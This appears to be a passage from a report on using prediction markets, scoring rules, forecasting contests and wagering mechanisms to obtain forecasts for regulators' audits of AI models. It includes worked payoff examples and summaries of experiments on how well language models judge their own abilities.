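Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) point out in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that the expression in brackets is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the agent's belief matches the market price, however much the agent spent forming that belief.

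The table gives the firm's average earnings per question at *b* = $10, when one rival has traded honestly just before it.

| What the rival ran | Firm runs its strong model | Firm runs its cheap model | Advantage of the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.68 | $0.20 | $3.48 |
| The same cheap model | $3.48 | $0.00 | $3.48 |
| A strong model with independent errors | $1.46 | $0.07 | $1.39 |
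| The same strong model | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |

The cheap model's signal is a noisier version of the strong model's. If the rival has used the cheap model to move the price to 0.6, the firm's strong model will forecast 0.9 five times in eight, which earns the firm $2.26 on average, and 0.1 three times in eight, which earns it $5.51. The overall average is $3.48, which excludes the 20 cents the rival has already earned from the noisier signal. If the rival has used an identical strong model instead, the price already equals the firm's forecast and the firm can't earn anything by trading.

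A rival's strong model is also right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of those of the firm's model. The two models agree on 82% of questions, and when they do, the price should rise from 0.9 to about 0.988. When they disagree, the price goes back to 0.5.

### Duplicated effort

If the rival runs the same strong model and each firm is equally likely to trade first, the firm's strong model earns $3.68 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $1.84. Its cheap model would average 10 cents. The strong model's advantage therefore falls from $3.48 to $1.74, and the firm would no longer pay an extra $2 to run it, as it would if it were alone.

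If the rival instead runs its cheap model, the advantage is $3.48 again and the firm should pay the $2. The stable arrangement is therefore for one company to run the strong model and the other to run the cheap one. The regulator gets as good a forecast as if both had run the strong model and expects to pay the same $3.68, while the second company avoids spending $2 on information that the price already contains.

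At lower costs, several firms may run the same strong model. If *k* rivals run it and the trading order is random, a firm's expected advantage from running it too is $3.48/(*k* + 1). At an extra cost of $1, three firms will run it, each with a one-in-three chance of trading first, and two of the three runs will add no information to the price.

At higher costs, the market may get too little information. Suppose the strong model costs an extra $3 to run, and two firms choose their models in secret, without coordinating. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm runs the strong model about 28% of the time, and 52% of the time neither does, even though a single strong forecast would have covered its cost. The regulator can prevent this by publishing a fixed trading order, so that the later firm sees the price before it chooses a model. But a firm that always trades late would rarely have a reason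 to own a strong model.

Identical models are an extreme case. A second model with independent errors can be worth far more to the regulator than the market pays for it. In the earlier example, a regulator with one forecast of 0.1 is indifferent between releasing the audited model and restricting it. Two independent forecasts of 0.1 combine to about 0.012, so the regulator can release the model with some confidence. On average, the two forecasts together save the regulator $360 a question, while the firm that trades second earns $1.46. Raising *b* increases both firms' rewards in the same proportion, so the firm that trades first always gets the larger share, even though its forecast alone would not have changed the decision.

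### Substitutes and complements

The theory of these interactions borrows a distinction from ordinary goods. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, write *V*(*A*) for what a decision-maker expects to gain by acting on a signal *A*. A signal *B* is a substitute for *A* if it adds less when more of *A* is already known:

*V*(*A′* and *B*) − *V*(*A′*) ≥ *V*(*A* and *B*) − *V*(*A*), where *A′* is any less informative version of *A*.

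With the inequality reversed, the signals are complements. When deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a person can treat a barometer reading and a look at the clouds as substitutes. The temperature and the dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together and neither alone is much help in predicting it. The weak form of the definition allows *A′* to be only a whole signal or nothing, while the strong form also allows any partial or deliberately blurred version. The strong form matters because a trader can choose to reveal only part of what it knows.

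The value *V* depends on the decision, so the same two signals can be substitutes for one purpose and complements for another. Two strong models with independent errors are substitutes under the logarithmic rule, because the pair earns less than twice what one earns alone. They are complements for the regulator's decision, because one alone is worth nothing and the pair is worth $360. If the regulator paid traders whatever their forecasts saved it, as the efficient rule for a single agent does, whoever traded last would collect the whole $360.

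The V-shaped rule, which got the most effort from a single agent on a fixed budget, also does badly with two agents. It pays for naming the correct side when the question starts at 0.5. One strong model names the correct side 90% of the time. Adding a second with independent errors doesn't raise that accuracy, because when the two disagree the agent can only guess. An agent that trades last therefore earns nothing from running the second model. A third model would raise the accuracy to 97.2%.

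Complementary information creates the opposite problem to duplication, because firms may run too few models. Suppose the audited model passes a test only if it can both find a weakness in a network and exploit it. One firm can run a forecasting model that settles whether the audited model can find the weakness, and another firm can do the same for the exploit. If the two abilities are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, the market price starts at 0.25. At *b* = $10, the firm that trades first earns $2.16 on average and the one that trades second earns $3.47. If each run costs $2.50 and the order is random, a firm profits from running its model only if the other firm does too, because it earns $2.81 on average when both run and $2.16 when it runs alone. Both may therefore stay out, although together they would earn an average of $5.62 for $5.00 of computing.

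Chen and Waggoner asked whether a principal can always design payments that make a given set of signals substitutes, and their answer is mostly negative.

### Trading at once, waiting and bluffing

If the firm can trade both before and after its rival, it has to decide what to reveal in its first trade. In Chen and Waggoner's argument, the rival trades only once, so it reports honestly. The firm then works out what the rival knows from that trade and moves the price to the forecast that combines both signals. Whatever the firm did first, together they expect to earn the value of the combined signals minus the value of the starting price. Because this total is fixed, the firm earns most by choosing the first trade that minimizes the rival's expected profit.

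When the firm and its rival both have strong models with independent errors, the rival earns $1.46 if the firm trades at once and $3.68 if it waits, so the firm trades at once. If the firm bluffs by moving the price to 0.1 when it believes the probability is 0.9, it expects to lose $6.02 even after correcting the price at the end, and a rival who takes the trade as honest still expects to earn $11.17. In the example of the two network abilities, the rival earns $3.47 if the firm trades at once and $2.16 if it waits, so the firm waits.

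Chen and Waggoner prove this pattern for any number of traders, provided that each can infer the others' signals from the price. If the signals are strict substitutes in the strong sense, then in every equilibrium traders reveal what they know at their earliest opportunities. If the signals are strict complements in the strong sense, traders delay for as long as they can. Conversely, if signals are not strong substitutes, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium under some order of trading.

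Chen and colleagues identify which kinds of information lead to each result under the logarithmic rule. In one example, a batch of products is either well or badly made, and each customer sees only whether their own item breaks. The customers' observations are independent given the quality of the batch, and immediate honest trading is the only equilibrium. In the other example, each voter knows their own vote, and the votes decide the election. The votes are independent without conditioning on the election result. Immediate honest trading is then not an equilibrium, and if trading can go on forever, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) draws the same distinction by measuring how much information two traders' signals share about the outcome.

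Auditors that each ran their own practice tests on the audited model are like the customers, while specialists who each know about one necessary ability are more like the voters.

Auditors' errors will often be correlated, especially if their forecasting models share a base model. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, analyzes numerical forecasts with normally distributed errors, which might arise if auditors were predicting how long a model needs to finish an exercise. If agents have no common prior information and are equally accurate, they do best under the logarithmic rule by reporting honestly at once, as long as the correlation is at least −0.5. But an agent whose typical error is half the size of its rival's has a reason not to do so when the correlation is above 0.5, because the rival's report will help it cancel part of its own error. So the owner of the strongest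 model may have the most to gain by holding back. Under the quadratic rule, reporting honestly at once is never the best response in this setting.

A firm can also hold back only part of what it knows. Chen and Waggoner describe an event with two components, where both traders know the first and each has half of the information needed to predict the second. A firm in this position would trade immediately on the component its rival also knows and save its information about the other for later. If nobody trades in between, splitting the trade doesn't change what the firm earns, because moving the price from 0.5 to 0.7 and then from 0.7 to 0.9 pays the same in total as a single move from 0.5 to 0.9.

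Delayed information may still reach the price eventually. According to *Gaming Dynamic Parimutuel Markets*, the economist Michael Ostrovsky found a condition on contracts, called separability, which guarantees that the price in a logarithmic market converges to the forecast that all the traders' information supports. The earlier example of the two versions of the exercises, where the price stays at 0.5, violates this condition. Late convergence also may not be much use, because, as *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) notes, the information in market prices often becomes less useful as the outcome approaches. For example, a regulator that wants to plan its laboratory time in October gains little from a price that becomes accurate on the last day of trading.

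### The most the principal can lose

Since the payments between traders cancel, the regulator's maximum loss doesn't depend on how many agents trade. For a yes-or-no question that starts at 0.5, the maximum is *b* ln 2 ($6.93 at *b* = $10). For a question with *n* answers that start out equally likely, it is *b* ln *n*.

The starting price affects this limit. If a question about a hazardous ability starts at 0.1 and the answer is yes, the regulator can lose up to *b* ln 10, or $23.03.

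The limit also caps what all the agents together can expect to earn, so that small sum has to cover the cost of every forecasting model the regulator hopes to attract. For example, two firms might have strong models that make independent errors and each cost $5 more than a cheap one. If the trading order is random, *b* has to exceed about $20.50 before both firms run their strong models, compared with $14.37 for a single firm. The regulator's maximum loss then rises to about $14.

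A larger *b* also makes the price harder to move. *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (2023) describes a trade-off in which the market is unstable if small trades can swing the price, but the price may converge slowly if only large trades can move it. At *b* = $10, a firm that moves the price from 0.5 to 0.9 risks losing $16.09. At *b* = $1,000, a firm that can risk only $16.09 can move the price from 0.5 to at most 0.508, so a small auditor with an excellent model would have almost no influence.

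### Rules that remove the reason to wait

Ghoneim and Williamson prevent strategic timing by changing what the principal scores each agent against. In their market for agents that trade once but choose when, the principal scores each agent against whichever price in the market's history is furthest from the agent's own report, so no agent gains by waiting. A firm whose strong model duplicates its rival's earns $3.68 instead of nothing, which restores its incentive to run the model, but the regulator pays twice for the same information. For agents that trade repeatedly, the principal counts only the last report. It scores that report against what the other agents believed before anyone influenced them, which those agents must report separately.

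Payments no longer cancel under these rules, so the maximum loss grows with the number of agents. With ten agents and the quadratic rule, it is 40 times the maximum loss of an ordinary market that starts at 0.5. Under the logarithmic rule, the loss is unlimited unless the regulator forbids reports very close to 0 or 1.

Ban compares three alternatives. One pays every agent the full score of the final price, so all of them gain from making it accurate. But people with no information can join and collect the same payment, so the principal's loss has no limit unless it restricts who can take part. Another scores each of an agent's trades and pays only the lowest score. Agents therefore trade only once, and the price doesn't reflect anything they learn afterwards, such as the result of a later run of the model.

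Ban favours the remaining alternative, discounting, which multiplies each score by a factor that shrinks over time. A steep enough discount makes agents trade promptly and honestly under fairly mild conditions, while the principal's expected loss stays limited. Discounting fails when the signals are exactly related given the outcome. In Ban's example, each signal is the true value plus or minus the same unknown amount, so anyone who has seen both kinds knows the answer. Suppose an expert receives one signal on Sunday and another on Tuesday. Speaking on Sunday would give the public a 50% chance of knowing the answer on Monday, whereas an expert who stays quiet keeps a 75% chance of being able to announce it on Tuesday.

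Chen and colleagues proposed an earlier form of discounting that applies the same factor to the old price and the new one. It makes bluffing less attractive but doesn't rule it out. They prove that the gap between the price and the full-information forecast shrinks exponentially.

Discounting can discourage agents from using a strong model, because it may take longer to run. If the discount factor has fallen to 0.8 by the time the strong model finishes, its forecast earns $2.94 on average under Chen and colleagues' version instead of $3.68, and a rival with a faster model may have traded already. Ban suggests reducing the factor with each trade instead of over time, which would penalize a slow model less when there are few trades.

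*Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) describes a market that collects trades in frequent batches, which is another way to reduce the pressure to be first. If two firms submit the same strong forecast in one batch and split the reward, each gets $1.84, the same as their average under a random order. With batching, the firms would no longer race to trade first, but they would still duplicate each other's computing.

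### Betting on a shared model

A price answers only one question, while an audit may need predictions for hundreds. Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, replace the shared price with a shared hypothesis, which can be the weights of a statistical model or a list of predictions. They call this the Crowdsourced Learning Mechanism, and it works as follows:

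1. The principal posts a starting hypothesis *w*₀ and announces a loss function *L*(*w*; *X*), which measures the hypothesis's error on test data *X*.
2. A participant proposes changing the current hypothesis *w* to *w′* and pays a deposit large enough to cover any loss.
3. The principal posts *w′*, and the next participant can change it again.
4. After betting closes, the principal reveals the test data, and each participant's profit or loss is *L*(*w*; *X*) − *L*(*w′*; *X*), the amount by which its change reduced the error.

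The intermediate losses cancel when the payments are summed, as in a market scoring rule, so the principal pays a total of *L*(*w*₀; *X*) − *L*(*w*_T; *X*), where *w*_T is the final hypothesis. With a logarithmic loss on a single question, the mechanism is the logarithmic market scoring rule.

In their linear regression example, outcomes lie between −1 and 1, the loss is *α*/2 times the mean squared error, and a participant deposits 2*α* times the distance it moves the weights. With *α* = $100 and starting weights of zero, the principal can lose at most $50. A participant that moves the weights by 0.3 and cuts the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.16 deposits $60 and earns $4.50.

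The mechanism requires participants to reveal the change itself to everyone as soon as they make it. Abernethy and Frongillo consider this an advantage over the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million to the first team to improve the company's film recommendations by 10%. That contest gave teams a reason to keep their techniques secret, and it made a 9.9% improvement worth nothing. In their mechanism, an agent with one useful idea can add it to the shared hypothesis and get paid for that alone.

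How much a firm reveals depends on what the participants are editing. If the shared hypothesis is a list of predictions for the test questions, the security firm reveals those predictions and keeps its strong model private, but the regulator has nothing to reuse in the next audit. If the hypothesis is a set of weights, the regulator and every competitor get a working predictor. That gives the firm another reason not to use its best model, so it might contribute a weaker one.

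A regulator whose own losses from bad predictions match *L* can also choose how much of the benefit to keep. If it pays out the full reduction in its losses, its net loss is the same as under the starting hypothesis, however good or bad the final one is. If it pays out half, it keeps half of any improvement and recovers half of any damage, but agents also earn half as much from using a costly model.

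Chen and Waggoner show that whether improvements are substitutes or complements affects timing here too. A participant whose improvement is worth more when added to someone else's has a reason to wait for the other to post first, so a regulator that closes the betting early may never see the waiting participant's improvement.

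## Do stakes and contests reveal who has the better model?

A regulator could give one prize to the best forecaster, as many forecasting tournaments and data-science contests do, instead of paying for every forecast. It could also ask agents to bet money on their forecasts and treat a large stake as a sign of a good forecasting model. Either way, the regulator would compare agents directly and wouldn't need to know what any model costs. Both methods work only if the best model tends to win and the agents know how good their models are.

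### Why a single prize distorts forecasts

A proper scoring rule no longer rewards honesty when only the top score earns anything. Suppose the security firm believes the audited model will pass the network test with probability 0.8, and knows that its only rival will report 0.9. The regulator scores both reports with the quadratic rule and gives the prize to the higher score. If the firm reports 0.8, it wins only when the model fails, which it considers 20% likely. But if it reports 0.91, it wins whenever the model passes, which it considers 80% likely. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) use the same beliefs to show this result in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*.

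A contest also weakens the reward for a better model. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, work out the equilibrium for a single question when one contestant has useful information and the other has none. Both report 0 or 1. The uninformed contestant picks a side at random, and the informed one picks the more likely side. Half the time they pick the same side, and a coin toss decides the winner. The firm would therefore win 70% of such contests with its strong model, which is right 90% of the time, and 55% with its cheap model, which is right 60% of the time. It will spend $5 more on the strong model only if the prize exceeds $33.33, twice the $16.67 needed under the V-shaped rule.

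Monroe and colleagues prove that even a large number of questions does not ensure honest forecasts when one contestant is far ahead, contrary to what some forecasters have assumed. Under the quadratic rule, a firm that puts probability *r* on its favoured side of every question beats a rival who always reports 0.5 if the firm is right on more than a fraction (*r* + 0.5)/2 of the questions. In a 20-question audit, a firm that honestly reports 0.9 has to be right more than 14 times to win. If it instead reports 0.7, halfway to its rival's forecast, it has to be right more than 12 times. Reporting 0.7 lowers the firm's expected score but makes it more likely to win, and it gives the regulator a less informative forecast.

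The leader also has little reason to improve. Suppose the firm runs its middling model, which is right 75% of the time, and reports 0.51 for its favoured side on every question. To beat the same rival, it needs 11 correct answers out of 20, which it gets 98.6% of the time. The strong model would raise its chance of winning to almost 100%, but costs $80 more over the 20 questions. The firm would use the strong model only for a prize of about $5,800 or more.

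Contestants can report more honestly when the contest is less one-sided. Monroe and colleagues show that two contestants report roughly what they believe if each thinks it could win and is uncertain enough about the other's report and the outcomes. These conditions tend to fail in a long contest, because the gap between the better and worse forecasters' scores grows.

Strategic reporting also takes effort away from forecasting. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who built the winning entry in a 2017 college basketball contest run by Kaggle, a data-science platform. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. An auditor in such a contest might use its computing power to predict other auditors' submissions.

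Even if every contestant reported honestly, the winner might not have the best model. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in an earlier version of their paper, note that a perfect forecaster can have no chance of winning. For example, if the true probability is 0.5 and two rivals report 0.4 and 0.6, one of them always scores higher than the forecaster who reports 0.5. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) tentatively concludes that winning is strong evidence of superior ability only when the better forecasters are not reliably close to the true probabilities. Its model assumes that contestants make independent errors, which is doubtful for auditors whose forecasting models share a base model.

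### A lottery that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. With a finite number of yes-or-no questions, such a contest has finitely many possible results, but an agent can report infinitely many probabilities, so some different reports must give the same chance of winning. They solve this by awarding the prize by lottery, with odds that depend on accuracy.

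Their first mechanism, ELF, works with scores between 0 and 1. When *n* agents forecast one question, each agent's chance of winning is

(1/*n*) × [1 + own score − average score of the others].

These chances are never negative and add up to 1. An agent can't change the other agents' scores, so it has the best chance of winning when it maximizes its own expected score, which it does by reporting its true belief. In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the firm expects to win 50.5% of the time if it is honest and 49.9% if it reports 0.91. Because there is only one prize, the firm prefers a higher chance of winning however much it dislikes risk.

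ELF gives the most accurate forecaster the best chance of winning. For two forecasters and one question, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other incentive-compatible mechanism picks the better forecaster more often. But the advantage is small. Under the quadratic rule, the strong model's expected score is 0.91 and the cheap model's is 0.76, so a firm with the strong model beats one with the cheap model 57.5% of the time.

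Their second mechanism, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the probability that it selects the best forecaster approaches 1. The firm with the strong model would beat the one with the cheap model about 75% of the time over 20 questions and 98% over 200.

Witkowski and colleagues do not model running costs. They distinguish their contests from better-known ones in which participants choose how hard to work, and their theorems take each agent's belief as given. Under ELF, switching from the cheap model to the strong one raises the firm's chance of winning by 0.15/*n*, so the prize must be at least $66.67 with two agents, or $333 with ten, to cover the extra $5. Over 20 questions, I-ELF needs a smaller prize per question. If the rival runs the cheap model, the strong model adds about 25 percentage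 points to the firm's chance of winning, so a prize of about $400, or $20 a question, is enough.

I-ELF guarantees honesty only if an agent can learn nothing about one question from information about another. Audit questions about the same model rarely meet this condition, since a model that fails one network exercise is more likely to fail the next. A version of ELF handles correlated questions, but it lacks I-ELF's guarantee that the best forecaster almost always wins in the long run. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) studies how to choose a good forecaster when questions are correlated.

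### Letting agents choose their stakes

In a wagering mechanism, each agent submits a forecast and an amount of money to bet on it. The stake is a bet on accuracy, unlike a deposit that an agent forfeits for cheating. The standard version is the weighted-score mechanism, which pays an agent that stakes *w*

*w* × (own score − average of all scores, weighted by stake).

If the other agents stake *W* in total, this equals

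[*wW*/(*w* + *W*)] × (own score − the others' weighted average score).

The factor in front always grows with *w*, so an agent that expects to beat the others should stake as much as the rules allow, and one that expects to lose should stake nothing. A firm with a small expected advantage therefore makes the same bet as a firm with a large one. The payments add up to zero, so the agents as a group cannot recover any of their running costs unless the regulator adds money.

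Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, change the payment so that the size of the stake carries information. Their mechanism, WALLA, pays

*w* × (own score − *b* − *cw*).

Here *b* is a baseline that depends only on the other agents' forecasts and stakes, and *c* is a constant that makes large stakes progressively more expensive. The agent can't affect *b*, so honest forecasting is best whatever the others do. If *A* is the amount by which the agent expects to beat the baseline, its expected profit is

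*wA* − *cw*².

The slope of this expression is *A* − 2*cw*, which is zero at *w* = *A*/(2*c*). Substituting that stake gives

*A*²/(2*c*) − *A*²/(4*c*) = *A*²/(4*c*).

An agent with no expected advantage should stake nothing. For an agent with an advantage, doubling that advantage doubles the best stake and quadruples the profit. The table applies this to the firm's three models when every rival runs the cheap model, with the quadratic rule and *c* = 0.001 per dollar.

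| Firm's forecasts | Expected advantage | Best stake | Profit before running cost | Profit after running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 or 0.40 | 0 | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |
| 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.0525 | $26.25 | $0.69 | −$0.41 |
| 0.90 or 0.10 | 0.15 | $75.00 | $5.63 | +$0.53 |

Only the strong model covers its cost, although the middling model is also better than the rivals' models. Profit grows with the square of a model's advantage, so a clear lead earns disproportionately more than a narrow one. Specialists therefore earn more than generalists with the same average advantage. A model with an advantage of 0.30 on half the questions and none on the rest earns twice as much as one with an advantage of 0.15 on all of them.

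WALLA does not include the running costs in the last column. Its *cw* term is a charge for betting, not for computing, and Luo, Pennock and Wang do not let agents choose between models. An agent that could choose would run the stronger model when the increase in *A*²/(4*c*) exceeded the extra running cost. The regulator could strengthen that incentive by lowering *c*, but would then risk a larger loss. With scores between 0 and 1, the regulator can lose up to 1/(4*c*) on a question, or $250 here, however many agents take part.

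WALLA rewards an agent for beating the others, and an agent can add information without doing so. If one rival also runs a strong model, the firm has no expected advantage and should stake nothing, even when the two models make independent errors. Here the market scoring rule pays the second firm $1.46 on average, because its forecast improves the price. Agents that know they are behind also stake nothing, which could leave the leader with nobody to bet against. Luo, Pennock and Wang expect changes in models and questions to keep enough agents uncertain about their standing.

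In one version of the mechanism, WALLA I, an agent with no forecasting model can earn more than the firm with the strong one. WALLA I's baseline is the weighted average of the other agents' scores. Suppose two rivals stake equal amounts and report 0.9 and 0.1. Their scores average 0.59 whatever the outcome, while a report of 0.5 always scores 0.75. An agent who knows the rivals disagree like this can stake $80 and make a guaranteed $6.40. WALLA II prevents this by using as its baseline the score of the rivals' average forecast, which here is also 0.5. But it loses another desirable property, since an agent can now gain when a rival's forecast improves.

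### What the stakes revealed in experiments

Luo, Pennock and Wang tested WALLA with four small language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. They left the models unchanged and gave each a small extra network, which learned from past payouts how much to stake. The network's input was the model's internal state after the model had read the question.

In one test, several copies of a medical model answered research questions, and one copy chosen at random received the relevant abstract. Copies answered 87.6% of questions correctly with the abstract and 63.1% without it. Weighting four copies' forecasts by their stakes gave 87.0% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for a simple average. With eight copies, the figures were 87.1% and 67.2%. The stakes therefore identified the copy with better information, but this was a fairly easy case because each copy's input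 showed whether it had received an abstract.

Stakes were less reliable when the agents were different models. On a set of medical exam questions, the stake-weighted forecast was right 81.2% of the time. A simple average managed 76.5%, the best single model 79.8%, and a method trained centrally on all the models' internal states 82.7%. But the rank correlation between the models' stakes and their scores on each question was only 0.24, and it was 0.45 on a general-knowledge test. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the larger stake always came from the better forecast.)

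Overconfidence weakens the signal, as two of the models show. On the medical exam, Gemma 2 answered 62.9% of questions correctly and Llama 3.1 answered 79.0%, yet they staked the same amount on average. Gemma 2 lost money while Llama 3.1 made a profit. When the researchers corrected Gemma 2's confidence, its average stake fell by an eighth, its losses halved, and Llama 3.1 staked more. An overconfident agent therefore has a financial reason to correct its confidence, but until it does, its stakes mislead the regulator.

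### Do AI agents know how good they are?

An agent can choose the best stake, *A*/(2*c*), only if it can estimate its own advantage. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) tested a simpler form of self-knowledge by asking six language models to predict whether they would solve each of 93 software-engineering tasks in one attempt, and how many tokens (units of text) they would use. Fradkin and Krishnan compared the predictions with actual attempts, then used the predictions to calculate bids in a simulated auction.

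| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
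| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

The models' actual success rates differed by about 5 percentage points, while their predicted rates differed by more than 31. Only the two Claude models predicted success on individual tasks better than simply assuming the model's average success rate for every task. The models also predicted their token use poorly. Gemini predicted about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000. An agent that made errors like this would have trouble deciding whether a strong model was worth running.

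In the auction, each model bid alone against a random price between $0 and $1, and failure carried a $2 penalty. The lowest price at which a model expects to break even is

(token cost + $2 × probability of failure) / probability of success.

A model that estimates its chance of success at less than two-thirds needs more than $1, so it never wins. This explains most of the gap in wins between Gemini and GPT-5.2, which solved the same share of tasks. A buyer who took winning as a sign of ability would have concluded that Gemini was far better.

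Telling the models about their past performance corrected their overall confidence but didn't help them much in predicting which tasks they would fail. Given a short summary of its success rate and earlier over- or underconfidence on other tasks, the average model predicted 80.6% success, close to the actual 79.0%. But the predictions still didn't beat the constant forecast, and average profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082.

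Fradkin and Krishnan also let the six models bid for 50 tasks in a live system. The bidding system solved 29 tasks in the first run but only 23 in the second. They attribute most of that drop to Gemini, which bid aggressively and won work that other models would have done better. GPT-5.2 working alone under the same limits solved 24, and a system in which one model assigned all the tasks solved 27. These differences are too small, and the results too variable, to establish which method is best. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge their own abilities more accurately.

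An auditor instead needs to know how well its model forecasts another model's results, and how its forecasts compare with its rivals'. *MarketBench* doesn't test this, but an agent that misjudges its own success rate by 12 or 17 percentage points may well misjudge how it compares with its rivals too.

### Play money and arguments

In Todasco's pilot, where models forecast other models' results, fictional stakes made little difference to accuracy, but the larger stakes went with more correct forecasts:

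| Stake in fictional coins | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The payment rule alone doesn't explain this pattern. The bets paid even odds, and each agent had a limited total to stake, so an agent that only wanted to maximize its expected winnings would have put the maximum on its surest bets and the minimum on the rest. The models seem to have spread their stakes more gradually because they were cautious or were imitating human gamblers. A regulator couldn't count on an agent betting real money to do the same.

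The stakes are also a better guide to the questions than to the forecasters. Of three runs of Mistral Large 2, the least accurate was right 76.8% of the time and ended with 6.7 million coins, while the most accurate was right 82.3% of the time and ended with 4.8 million. A run of Qwen 3 Max that bet one coin on every question in the first round was right 79.0% of the time overall and still finished with 6.3 million. Comparing winnings would therefore tell the regulator little about who had the better forecasting model.

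Accuracy improved faster in runs with stakes, rising 12.0 percentage points from the first round to the last, compared with 2.9 without stakes (p = .011). Part of the difference comes from their lower first-round accuracy, which was 75.3% compared with 79.4%. The instructions also addressed one group as careful forecasters and the other as expert gamblers, so the pilot can't separate the effect of stakes from that of wording. Todasco also ran the pilot by hand through chat websites, and the coins were worth nothing.

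*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) applies market terms to a different kind of experiment. One copy of a language model, the market maker, answers a question and states a probability. A second copy, the trader, argues for whatever would move that probability the most. They continue until the last three probabilities lie within 0.2 of one another or the market maker has given ten answers. Across five tests, the Qwen models' final answers were an average of 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than their first ones. The GPT models gained an average of 2.7 points on a test of common misconceptions and lost an average of 1 point on a test about justice.

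Nobody in these experiments puts up a stake or loses money for being wrong, and the trader's goal is to move the probability, whether or not the move is right. Both roles use the same model, so neither has a better one. The results suggest that some models benefit from reconsidering an answer after seeing objections, but they don't show that financial incentives work.

### How long a record has to be

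A regulator can look at past forecasts instead of relying on stakes. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a public benchmark that does this for AI forecasters, using questions from Polymarket. To prevent copying, each agent first submits a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecasts and reveals them only after the deadline. The benchmark then compares the agent's squared error with that of the market price, so an agent that repeats the price scores zero.

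They prefer this score to trading profit because profit also depends on timing and bet size. They cite the example of *Prediction Arena*, in which AI traders lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi but an average of 1.1% on Polymarket.

The drawback is that small differences take many forecasts to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an advantage of 0.02 in squared error takes about 350 forecasts to detect with 80% probability, and an advantage of 0.01 takes about 1,400. Their published leaderboard comes from a simulation, so it isn't evidence about any real model. By the same reasoning about sample size, the regulator could tell the firm's strong model from its cheap one, a difference of 0.15, in about 17 independent questions. An audit of 20 questions might be enough to do that, but not to separate two good models. Either task would take more questions if they were correlated.

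### What a stake is worth as evidence

Suppose an overconfident firm runs a model that always reports 0.9 or 0.1 but is right only 60% of the time. The firm believes it has the same advantage as the firm with the strong model, so under WALLA it also stakes $75. Its model's true expected score is 0.67, worse than the cheap model's 0.76, and it loses an average of $12.38 a question, while the other firm gains $5.63. On the first question, the regulator can't tell the two firms apart. After a few dozen questions their account balances should be very different, but by then the regulator could tell them apart from their forecasting records alone.

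A regulator should therefore treat a stake much like a stated probability and adjust it for how accurate the same agent's forecasts were when it made similar stakes in the past. If an agent has a long record, a larger stake can be good evidence that a particular forecast is reliable. Comparing stakes between agents needs more care, because the differences may come from overconfidence, caution or wealth. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest combining bids with a quality score based on past calibration, reputation for similar tasks and, where possible, independent checks of the work. A new model on a new kind of audit question would have almost no record, so its stake should count for very little.

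The regulator can't tell from a stake, even a perfectly calibrated one, whether an agent has used its best model. A firm that left its strong model idle to save money would honestly stake $26.25 on its middling one, the same amount as a firm with no strong model.

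## How can bets be settled when the audit has no ready answer?

Every payment described so far has depended on somebody eventually supplying the right answer. For most audit questions, the regulator would have to run a test to find the answer, and if it tests everything, the market adds little beyond an early estimate. Suppose the regulator has 400 yes-or-no questions about a model and can test only 20 of them, but wants prices it can trust on the other 380. It may also have questions that no feasible test can answer, such as how much the model would help criminals after its release.

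### Testing a random sample

The simplest solution is to draw 20 questions at random after betting closes and pay only on those. Each bet then has a 5% chance of counting, so the regulator has to multiply the payments on tested questions by 20 to keep the same incentive. Under the logarithmic rule, *b* rises from $10 to $200, and the security firm still expects to earn $3.68 a question with its strong model. To make the firm spend an extra $5 on that model, *b* now has to exceed $287 instead of $14.37.

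But the firm's earnings vary much more when only the 20 tested questions count than when all 400 do. If it reports 0.9 on a tested question, it wins $117.56 when it is right and loses $321.89 when it is wrong, compared with $5.88 and $16.09 when every question counts. The standard deviation of its earnings per question rises from $6.59 to $33.56. It expects to earn $1,472 in total either way. It is practically certain to make a profit when every question counts, but when only 20 count, it has about a 1.1% chance of getting six or more of those forecasts wrong and losing money.

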